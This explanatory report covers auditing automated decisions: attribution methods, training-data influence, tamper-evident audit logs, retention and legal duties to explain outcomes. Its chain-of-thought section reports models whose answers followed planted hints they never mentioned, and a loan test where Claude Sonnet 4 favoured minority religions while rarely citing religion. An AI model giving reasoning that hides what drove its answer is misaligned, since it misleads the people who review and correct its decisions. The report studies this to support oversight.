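The problem of the note and the prescription also arises with real passages. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave three open models cybersecurity questions with six passages each and compared four attribution methods. With the largest model, the passage that ContextCite ranked first produced 57% of the accuracy gain from all six when it was used alone. Removing it lost only 7% of that gain, because the other five were usually enough.

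The model's training can hide a passage's effect in the same way. Trinh and colleagues trained each model on the source of three of the six passages and then scored the passages again. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had already learned from. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

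A low score can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant, that another passage repeated it, or that the model had already learned its content in training. If the agency had trained its model on old awards, withholding the policy manual might not change the recommendation, even though the manual contains the rule that the model applied.

Other researchers have had more success using classifiers called probes to tell whether an answer came from the supplied text or the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when either source alone was enough to answer a question, models drew on the text in 87.1% of cases. But the probes did worse when the answer's wording also appeared in an unrelated passage, so they are not yet a sound basis for telling an individual applicant where her result came from.

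#### What a citation proves

Many systems add citations to their answers. Trinh and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which measures how much a source affected the answer, from corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports it. Citations are corroborative. A model could recommend 14 hours, cite the assessor's report for Ms R.'s mobility need, and leave out the application form that led it to propose a cut. A reader who checked the citation would find it accurate and would not notice the omission.

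Citations still help readers check whether an answer is true, which ablation cannot do. Trinh and colleagues warn that a system might discard a passage with a low influence score even though a reader needs it to verify the answer. The agency should keep the citations and the passages, and treat neither as a measurement of influence.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning is complete

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may omit information that influenced the answer, so an agency that stores it as the reasons for a recommendation may have an incomplete record. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint had an effect, and they check whether the model mentioned it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes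 a typical failure, in which the answer follows a misleading hint while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted how often this happens with open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the parameters. These models write long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. A hint had influenced the answer in 10,506 cases.

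| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of these cases. The thinking text mentioned the hint in almost 88% of them. But a mention is weaker than an admission that the hint decided the answer, and the result depends on how one counts. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic graders to judge whether models had acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. One grader found acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases and the other in 82.6%. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to please the user, the graders differed by 43 percentage points.

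Planted hints are artificial, so a test with realistic decisions is more relevant to an agency or a lender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models screen job applicants and decide on loans and student admissions. They changed one attribute in each application and compared the decisions on the two versions. They flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

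In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated 2,500 loan applications in two versions that differed only in the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one.

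The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The models' reasons also appeared in their output more often than the loan example suggests. In most combinations of model and attribute that Arcuschin and colleagues did not flag, the attribute had an effect but appeared in the model's output too often to count as hidden.

Their method gives good evidence about how a model behaves overall but weak evidence about any one person's decision, because the model answered each version of an application only once and some decisions may have flipped by chance. A lender could conclude from the 3.7 points that religion affects the model's decisions. To learn whether it probably affected a particular applicant's decision, the lender would have to rerun that applicant's case many times.

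An organisation should store the stated reasoning, including the thinking text if the supplier provides it, as part of the output. Investigators can use it to decide which data to remove first. If the reasoning does not mention a piece of data, that is no evidence that the data had no effect.

### Which training data shaped the model

If the agency replaced its formula with a model trained on 12,000 old awards, someone might ask whether their file had influenced the model. The direct test is to retrain the model without that file and compare the results.

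Retraining a small model without one file takes seconds, and the effect is usually tiny. Suppose the model only predicted the average award, 14 hours of care a week, and the agency removed a file with an award of 40. The prediction would fall by 26 hours divided by the 11,999 remaining files, or about eight seconds a week. Removing a group of files has a much larger effect. If caseworkers in one district had cut hours too harshly for years, the agency could retrain without all of that district's awards and see whose recommendations changed.

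#### Influence functions

Retraining a large language model once for each training example is out of the question. Data Shapley, which applies Shapley values to training examples, has the same problem, since it generally requires repeated retraining, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The influence of a training example z on an output q is roughly

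g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the training example z, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase its error on z, and g(q) is the corresponding gradient for the output q. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the error near the trained parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions after correcting for curvature, learning z also made q more likely.

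The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that large networks usually violate this assumption and that the usual fixes change what the formula measures. Even the exact effect of removing one example depends on chance events in training. Removing examples one at a time can also miss effects that several have together, for the same reason that removing only the psychiatric note shows nothing.

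Early versions were unreliable on larger networks and required too much computation for language models. Later versions compress the gradients, approximate the Hessian, or use information from each stage of training instead of only the finished model.

#### How accurate the estimates are

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared several of these methods with real retraining in *dattri-LLM* (September 2026). They trained three models on 512 short texts, then repeated the training 50 times with a different text missing each time. They measured how well each method's ranking of the 50 texts matched the real effects, with 1 as a perfect match. The best method scored 0.845 on the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters, but ran out of memory on the larger ones. A version of it that needs less memory scored 0.762 on the smallest model, 0.639 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.633 at 7 billion, so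 model size explains only part of the drop from 0.845.

The software can also process models with 110 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues did not check its accuracy at that size. Their test was favourable in one respect, because each repetition replayed the same training run with one text missing. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) averaged over 50 random starts and used a method that examines only the finished model. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.40 with the real effects of removing single training examples.

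LoRIF's main achievement is scale. Li and colleagues applied it to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples from the last stage of its training. After one pass through all the examples, the stored gradients took up about 1.4 terabytes, and the system could answer 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Another AI model rated the relevance of the top-ranked example for each query, giving an average of 2.91 out of 5. Nobody has yet validated the method on the much larger body of text that such a model first learns from.

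Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked training examples for a fact contain that fact. They trained small models with and without the sentences that link two things, such as Paris and France, and selected the facts that a model knew only if it had seen those sentences. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both halves of the fact. With one method, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one half, such as Paris alone. Sentences without the full fact may well have helped the model, but an auditor looking for the source of a fact would have to sift through many of them.

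Removing the linking sentences lowered the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that Wikipedia supported well. The test was multiple choice, so some of the remaining correct answers may be good guesses. Even so, if an organisation deletes the obvious records of a sensitive fact, a model trained on the remaining data may still produce it.

A ranking of training examples suggests which records may have influenced the outcome. An investigator can use it to choose a group of records, but should retrain the model, or at least a smaller one, without them before stating that they shaped the result. A deployer that rents its model can't choose the records this way or retrain the model, so it has to ask the developer.

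### What to compute, and when

The agency should always record which data were available and which values the software read. If the software uses a formula or small model, the agency should also rerun each assessment with each input removed in turn. Four extra runs for each of 12,000 assessments make 48,000 runs a year, which a computer can finish in seconds.

It should do this before the caseworker opens the file, because the results show where an error would matter most. In Ms R.'s case, correcting the relative's entry would remove the whole proposed cut. A dementia diagnosis would bring her hours only to 17, and the highest mobility score only to 16. The screen can prompt the caseworker to confirm the relative's entry by telephone without revealing the recommended figure.

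Testing a language model this way for every assessment takes too many runs. With ten retrieved passages and 20 runs for each version, one case takes 11 × 20 = 220 runs, and a year's assessments take 2.64 million. If the agency runs the test only when someone appeals, 100 appeals take 22,000 runs. The agency should also change sensitive attributes across a large set of test files before it adopts each new version of the model, since no single appeal would reveal an effect of 3.7 points.

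When someone challenges an outcome, the agency should first rerun the case with the disputed fact corrected. If the outcome stays the same, it should rerun the case with related records removed together. With ten or fewer inputs, it can try every combination, which means at most 1,024 runs. Shapley values are useful only if someone needs to divide a joint effect among the inputs. Examining the training data makes sense if the complaint is about how the model treats a group of people or whether the developer was allowed to train on certain records.

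The wording should go no further than the evidence.

| Evidence | What the agency can write | What it should not write |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and data list | "The software had access to the hospital letters." | "The software used the letters." |
| Log of values read | "The software read the dementia field." | "The recommendation was based on the dementia field." |
| One input removed | "Without the relative's entry, the software would have recommended 18 hours instead of 14." | "The entry determined the decision." |
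| Related inputs removed together | "The note and the prescription together cost three hours. Either would have been enough." | "The note had no effect." |
| Shapley value | "Compared with a file that has neither record, the note's share is −1.5 hours." | "Deleting the note would restore 1.5 hours." |
| Repeated runs of a language model | "The model recommended 14 hours in 90 of 100 runs with the form and in 20 without it." | "The form caused the recommendation." |
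| Citation or stated reasoning | "The model cited the assessor's report." | "The model relied only on the assessor's report." |
| Estimated influence of training data | "One method ranks these awards among the most influential." | "The model learned this from these awards." |

If the agency can no longer rerun a case, for example because a supplier has withdrawn the model, it can still report which data the software read. It should also say that it does not know whether those data changed the outcome.

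## Protecting the records from alteration and from disclosure

When the agency reports that its software used an outdated entry, Ms R. has to trust that nobody has edited the record since. The people with the most reason to edit it may work for the agency, and some of them may administer the database. The record also contains her health data. The agency therefore has to make the trail hard to change unnoticed and hard to read without permission, and it has to delete the contents after some years.

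### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same data always produce the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Many audit trails use one called SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same SHA-256 code, or to recover the data from its code except by guessing.

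In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code of the entry before it. Suppose a caseworker cuts another applicant's care to 14 hours without telephoning first. The trail then has three entries: the recommendation, the length of the call and the approval. To illustrate the chain, a toy function adds the entry's number to the previous code, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous code is set to 000.

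| Entry | Original code | Code if the call becomes 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommendation: 14 hours | (0 + 14) × 37 = 518 | 518 |
| 2. Telephone call: 0 minutes | (518 + 0) × 37 = 19,166, so 166 | (518 + 8) × 37 = 19,462, so 462 |
| 3. Approval: 14 hours | (166 + 14) × 37 = 6,660, so 660 | (462 + 14) × 37 = 17,612, so 612 |

The applicant complains, and a manager changes the 0 to an 8. Anyone who recalculates the second code now gets 462, but the trail still contains 166. If the manager replaces the 166 with 462, the third entry no longer matches, because its code of 660 was calculated from 166. To hide the edit, the manager must replace every later code in the trail.

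With the toy function, it is easy to alter a record without changing its code, since a call of 1,000 minutes gives the same code as no call. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes.

### Insiders who rewrite the whole chain

Someone who controls the database can easily replace every later code. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its software can write about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core. If the home-care agency writes ten entries per assessment, an insider could rewrite a year's 120,000 entries in about three seconds. The new chain would be as consistent as the old one. In the example, it would end in 612 instead of 660, but only someone who had kept the 660 would notice.

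One defence is to mix a secret key into every code. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain with 500 attempts at five kinds of tampering, including deleting, reordering and forging entries, and detected every attempt. But the attackers in the test did not have the key, and the agency's own administrator might. Anyone who checks the codes also needs the key, and could use it to forge them.

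Digital signatures solve the second problem. The agency signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, which cannot produce signatures. An insider with access to the private key can still sign a rewritten chain. The agency can limit the damage by replacing the key regularly and destroying the old one, so that an intruder who breaks in on Friday cannot forge Thursday's entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this idea to work by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999. Replacing keys protects only earlier entries, because whoever controls the recording computer can write anything from then on.

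An outside witness protects the records better against insiders. Every night the agency sends its latest code, called a checkpoint, to someone it does not control. If the manager rewrites a March entry in June, the chain will no longer match the code the witness received in March. The manager could still edit an entry before that night's checkpoint is sent, but complaints usually arrive much later.

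*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later code depended on that entry. It also missed every fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Publishing checkpoints outside the system exposed all ten forks.

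### Merkle trees and short proofs

To prove with a chain alone that Ms R.'s record is in the trail, the agency has to supply every entry between her record and the next checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, joins the resulting codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing until one code, the root, is left. With 12,000 records, the first round of pairing leaves 6,000 codes, the second leaves 3,000, and the 14th leaves one.

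Suppose Ms R.'s record is number 4817. To check that it is in the trail, she combines its code with the code of record 4818, then with the joint code of records 4819 and 4820, then with that of records 4821 to 4824, and so on. She needs at most 14 codes, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is the first power of two above 12,000. If the result matches the root that the witness holds, her record was in the trail when the agency sent that root. At 32 bytes per code, the proof is at most 448 bytes, and it contains nobody else's data.

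The proofs grow slowly as the log gets longer. *Right to History* (2026) reports that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only about 3 kilobytes. The paper models its design on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Those logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. A witness can therefore check, without reading any of the trail, that the agency has only added to it.

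### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including the outdated entry about Ms R.'s relative and even deliberate falsehoods. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the program that runs a coding agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the program left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The program's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

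Logs can be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran another popular program exactly as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the program's records lacked actions the model had requested and gave no sign that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a weak way to detect altered records. When the researchers altered 115 records in one place each, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI reader flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. Comparing each record with a second log kept outside the program worked much better. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 untouched records.

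Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a second source is necessary to support a claim that a log is complete. If an operator never records an action, all the other entries, signatures and checkpoints remain valid and look the same as if the action had not taken place. In Zhao's example, a firm's signed log contains three emails from its AI agent, while the mail gateway, which other staff run, records four.

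The home-care agency can make the same kind of comparison with its payments to care companies, its telephone bills and its mailing company's count of letters. It should compare in both directions. If someone's paid care hours fall from 18 to 14 and the trail contains no decision, an entry is missing. If the trail contains a decision but the payments did not change, either the entry is false or nobody carried it out. A mismatch is only a reason to investigate. Zhao's fourth email, for example, might have come from a person using the agent's account.

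Serial numbers reveal some omissions. The agency should number each application on arrival, before the software processes it, so that a missing number points to a missing case. The prototype that Beshane tested rejects a log with a gap in its numbering. The software can also write an entry every hour, even if nothing has happened, so that missing entries show when recording stopped.

Applicants can also act as witnesses, because anyone who holds a signed receipt from Beshane's prototype can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry. If the agency printed a receipt on every decision letter, it would create 12,000 witnesses a year. Few would ever check, but an insider who wanted to remove a record could not know which applicants would.

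A gap in the records does not prove wrongdoing. If the agency loses an hour of entries while moving to a new server, auditors cannot tell from the gap whether a caseworker skipped calls during that hour. Zhao recommends that they report the question as undecidable, name the missing record, and treat the loss as a separate failing.

### What protection costs, and who should be the witness

Protecting the log would take little computing time or storage for an agency of this size. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a plain log took a median of 20 microseconds per entry, and the fully protected one took 48. At that rate, the agency's 120,000 entries a year would take less than six seconds to log, and at 512 bytes each they would fill about 61 megabytes. Beshane needed 97 milliseconds to build and sign a Merkle tree of 100,000 records. Neither benchmark includes the staff time for managing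 keys and comparing checkpoints, which is probably the larger expense.

Some systems publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that protecting 100,000 events, with one checkpoint per 100 events, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, a nightly checkpoint would cost the agency about $2,500 a year on the main network or less than $1 a year on the cheaper one.

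The main argument for a blockchain is that people in a dispute do not need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. That could matter if one company's AI agent gave instructions to another's and each company distrusted the other's records. The home-care agency does not have this problem, because its checkpoints can be held by an ombudsman or state auditor, whom applicants and courts already trust.

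Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a public log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, but they did not test their system against these alternatives. A time-stamping authority signs a code together with the current time. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines this service with a Merkle log. A blockchain does not preserve the records behind the codes or force an operator to publish on time. If someone published personal data on it by mistake, the agency could not remove the data.

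The agency would do better to email each night's root to two witnesses with different interests, such as the ombudsman and a charity for people who receive care. Someone also has to compare those roots with the trail regularly, or a rewritten chain could go unnoticed for years.

### Keeping the contents private

Witnesses receive only codes, but the trail combines health data from the hospital, the family doctor and the assessor. The agency can first replace names in the trail with a random number for each case and keep the table linking numbers to people in another system. This helps if a thief steals only the trail, but someone who knows when Ms R. had her assessment and that she had been in hospital twice might still recognise her. Because the agency holds the table, the data remain personal data for it under the GDPR.

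The agency should also encrypt each person's contents with keys used for no one else, and store the keys separately from the trail. Each of Ms R.'s assessments needs its own key, so that the agency can later erase an old assessment without losing the current one. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain covers only small records with a code for the contents, while the encrypted contents are stored separately. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But the operator derives those keys from one key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtained the batch key through a court order could read everything in the batch.

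Redaction is useful when someone needs only part of a record. If the software hashes each field separately before it hashes the whole record, the agency can give an auditor the date and outcome without the diagnosis. The auditor can still confirm that the date and outcome belong to the protected record.

#### Why hashing a diagnosis does not hide it

Beshane warns that storing only the hash of a sensitive field does not keep it confidential when the field has few possible values. The dementia field has two, so a thief can hash both and see which result matches the stored hash, without reversing it.

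Hashing several fields together helps very little. With six possible mobility scores, 0 to 20 hospital stays, and yes or no for both dementia and a live-in relative, the home-care formula has

6 × 21 × 2 × 2 = 504 possible sets of inputs.

Adding a date of birth within a 100-year range raises the number of possibilities to about 18 million. At a million guesses a second, a computer can try them all in 18 seconds.

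The software should therefore add a long random number to the contents before hashing them. It must keep that number secret, for example by encrypting it along with the contents. If the thief could read the number next to the hash, they would include it in each guess.

#### Who may read what

Least privilege applies to the people who read the trail as well as to AI agents.

| Reader | What they can open |
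|---|---|
| Ms R. | Her own record, and a list of who has opened it |
| Her caseworkers | Her record, while her assessment is open |
| Complaints staff | One case, after entering the complaint's number |
| Auditors | Dates, versions and outcomes for all cases, and the contents of sampled ones |
| Engineers | Versions, times and error messages |
| Database administrators | Encrypted contents, but no keys |
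| Outside witnesses | The nightly root |

The software that writes the trail should be able to add entries but not read old ones. Otherwise an attacker who took over an AI agent could use it to collect everybody's records.

The agency should also log each time someone opens a record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording every export from the trail as a new event, so investigators can see who inspected which evidence and when. A supervisor could compare this log with the list of open assessments to find a caseworker who had looked up a neighbour. The log is sensitive because it reveals whose cases are under investigation, so only a few people should be able to read it.

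### How long to keep the records

Some laws set a minimum period for keeping records, while the GDPR sets a limit without naming a number.

| Law | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Records needed to demonstrate compliance | At least three years after the decision |
| US: HIPAA | Policies and other required documentation | Six years after creation or after they were last in effect, whichever is later |
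| EU: GDPR | All personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |

*EU AI Act EUAI-Art.19*, from The Art of Service, explains that the period for which providers keep logs under the AI Act must also suit the system's purpose, and that other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. Deployers too must keep their logs for at least six months, according to Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act.

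The Colorado General Assembly gives version identifiers and lists of changes as examples of records a deployer may need to keep. A company that wants to show that its reviewers exercised independent judgement will also need records of individual reviews. Developers must keep their compliance records for three years after creating them. HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to an organisation's required documentation, not to patients' medical records, whose retention periods mostly come from state law. It is less clear whether routine access logs count as required documentation.

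Six months is often too short a time to keep logs. The unlawful cancellation of Australian job seekers' payments went unnoticed for about 17 months. If officials had deleted each log after six months, the first 11 months of evidence would have been gone by the time anyone looked. But a legal minimum does not justify keeping health data for decades. The agency has to decide how long someone might reasonably need a record, and document its reasons.

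### Erasing contents without breaking the chain

Deleting an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering, because the codes after it no longer match. The agency can avoid this by storing the contents elsewhere in encrypted form and putting in the chain only a code calculated from the contents and the secret random number. When the period ends, the agency destroys the key. The codes don't change, so the chain still passes every check, but nobody can read the contents of Ms R.'s record.

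The keys have to be independent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting a single event's key in their design achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Destroying the batch key would also erase everyone else's records in the batch, unless the operator first protected them with new keys. An independent random key for each of the agency's 12,000 yearly assessments would take only 384 kilobytes. To erase a record, the agency also has to destroy every backup of its key.

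#### Does this count as erasure?

The GDPR does not define erasure, and people who build these systems disagree about whether destroying a key is enough. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues that legally required deletion and an unbroken chain can coexist. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key is enough depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether someone can still link the remaining details to a person.

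Destroying the key arguably counts as erasure, because contents nobody can read can no longer harm or inform anyone. But the encrypted data still exist. A forgotten copy of the key might turn up, or someone might break the encryption decades later, when a diagnosis could still embarrass the person's family. The dates and case numbers left in the chain may also identify someone when combined with other files, such as the agency's payment records.

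The agency can avoid much of the dispute by deleting the encrypted contents as well. Kodathala's system does this, clearing the contents while leaving the rows and codes in place. Destroying the key is then needed mainly for copies that are hard to reach, such as old backups. Only an organisation that has put encrypted personal data on a blockchain or other permanent storage has to rely on key destruction alone, which is a good reason not to put the data there.

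The leftover code must not reveal the contents either. In Agent Flight Recorder, this code is a hash of the readable contents. If those contents had only a few hundred possible values, someone could still find the right one by guessing after the key was destroyed. The secret random number prevents this, as long as the agency destroys it too.

Key destruction also gives insiders a way to destroy evidence. The manager who could not hide the missing telephone call by editing the trail might try to erase the whole case by destroying its key. The agency should therefore record each destruction in the trail, require two people to approve it, and block it while a complaint or lawsuit is pending. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge ordered the company to produce records going back more than eight years.

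### A retention plan for the home-care agency

Suppose the agency is in an EU country where people have three years to sue over a care decision. The agency adds six months to allow for claims that are filed on the last day and reach it late.

| Part of the trail | How long the agency keeps it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of an assessment, and the link to a name | Three and a half years after the decision | It destroys the key and deletes the contents and the link |
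| Log of who opened the record | The same | The same |
| Formula versions, approvals and waivers | Three and a half years after the last decision they affected | It deletes any staff names and archives the rest |
| Codes and case numbers | Until all contents from that year are gone | It deletes them and keeps the year's last checkpoint as the new start of the chain |

The agency decided Ms R.'s case on 13 March 2026, so it will erase the contents, including the details of her relative, on 13 September 2029. Her next assessment will have its own key and erasure date. If she asked for erasure in 2027, the agency could probably refuse, because the GDPR makes exceptions for public tasks and legal claims. It should then close the record to everyone except staff handling a dispute.

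Under this plan, the agency never holds more than about 42,000 readable assessments, apart from those it keeps for a pending dispute.

Each month about 1,000 assessments reach their deletion date. Before destroying the keys, the agency should check for open complaints and search the records for any fault it has discovered since the assessments were made. If it learned in August 2029 that many files listed relatives who had moved out, it would have to find the affected people before September's deletion, because afterwards it could no longer tell who had lost hours they were owed.

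## Explaining an outcome to the person affected

People who have wrongly lost hours of care can often find the mistake long before the agency does, if the agency tells them which facts it relied on. Ms R., for example, knows who lives with her. If her caseworker had skipped the telephone call and approved the cut to 14 hours, her chance of getting those hours back would have depended largely on whether the agency told her in its letter who it thought lived with her.

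A person whose hours an agency has cut needs to learn from the explanation what the agency decided, when the change starts, what part the software played, which facts lowered her hours, where those facts came from, and how to have them corrected or the decision reviewed. The principal reasons for an outcome are the few specific facts that contributed most to it. The main laws on explanation each require some of this information, but none clearly requires all of it.

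### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) is the leading European ruling on what an explanation must contain. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

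CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything further. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court held that this information did not allow her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but when CK applied to have it enforced, the City of Vienna refused. It said the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

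CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. According to the expert, this included the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency also had to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

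The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because CK's credit standing was very good according to the information she received, yet the operator had refused her as a poor risk.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data a company used, and the company cannot refuse to explain its calculation on the grounds that it is complex.

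A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. A refused loan applicant who received a list of 300 model weights would still not know why the lender had refused. The home-care formula is short enough to print in a letter, but one sentence about her relative would still help Ms R. more.

The Court suggested a simpler method, saying the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK the extent to which different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "if your file had not listed a relative, you would have kept 18 hours". The Court left the choice to the Vienna court, so a counterfactual is not compulsory and not always enough.

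The words "actually applied" matter most to people who build these systems, because a company that did not record which version of the system it ran and which values it used can only guess at the procedure it applied. The Court added that if Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a different result from the one it calculated for the operator, it had to explain the difference.

#### Trade secrets and other people's data

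Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

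The company therefore no longer has the final say, but the procedure can be very slow. CK won her first judgment in October 2019 and was still arguing about its enforcement more than five years later, in a dispute about €10 a month. She can check the agency's facts about her by requesting a copy of her data, but even after the ruling she will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether its explanation is true.

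Because the right is tied to solely automated decisions, Ms R. could rely on it only if caseworkers simply followed the software's figure.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act helps people even when a human gave their case real attention. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that an affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

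The right covers almost all the uses on the Act's high-risk list, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices. EU or national law can make exceptions. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little for someone in CK's position. Article 86 also sets no deadline, does not define "main elements", and gives no right to have a fact corrected or a decision reviewed.

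The Act probably doesn't cover the home-care formula, but if the agency replaced the formula with a learned model, it should be ready to answer such requests by 2 December 2027. The agency would have to get most of the information it needs about the model from the developer.

### What Colorado requires

In Colorado, a private care company that cut Ms R.'s hours would have to send her a disclosure within 30 days of the decision, even if she did not ask for one. The disclosure would have to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain her rights. Staney reports that the adopted rules would give the company 15 days to answer if she asked for more information. Under the Act, that information includes the system's version and developer, and the types and sources of the data.

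The state's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, covered reasons in more detail. It required deployers to give specific principal reasons, and a reference to internal standards or policies was not enough. If a reason was an inference, such as a guess about a job applicant's socioeconomic status from their address and employment history, deployers had to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason was a score, they had to disclose the number. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord demands two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software has scored the tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

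The same draft stated that a deployer does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. It is unclear whether the rules adopted on 19 November keep this provision. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) notes that the October draft changed the contents of these disclosures, and National Law Review's summary of the adopted rules does not mention the provision. Removing it would help deployers little, because the Act itself requires them to describe the software's role, and they can't do that accurately without knowing what the role was.

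Even the August draft accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason. By that standard, a company could tell Ms R. that the reason was "household information", and she would have to guess which entry it meant.

#### The dispute over scores and sources

Business groups objected to disclosing scores. The October draft treated a final score, ranking or inference as personal data that people could obtain on request. Crenshaw asked the state to limit disclosure to the categories of data behind the score, because competitors or fraudsters might use the scores to work out how a model operates. He also wanted companies to name categories of sources, such as public records, instead of the individual data broker or database. He objected to a presumption that deployers know where their suppliers' data come from.

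Zweifel-Keegan's case against disclosing scores is stronger than his case against disclosing sources. A person in Colorado cannot have a score corrected, as he notes, so the number alone does not help much. But since 2011 American lenders have had to disclose a credit score that contributed to a refusal, and they still lend based on scores. The affected person often needs the name of a source. If a data broker supplied the false entry about Ms R.'s relative, the company could correct its own copy and receive the same error again with the broker's next update. Tracing a fact through several suppliers is hard, but a company that cannot do it is acting on information of unknown origin.

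Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the EU. The Act does not require deployers to disclose them, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The August draft would have required deployers to tell people that they were withholding something. A deployer in Colorado initially decides for itself whether to withhold a trade secret, and only the attorney general can take action against the deployer, whereas a company in the EU must give the secret to an authority or a court.

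### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It may not just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

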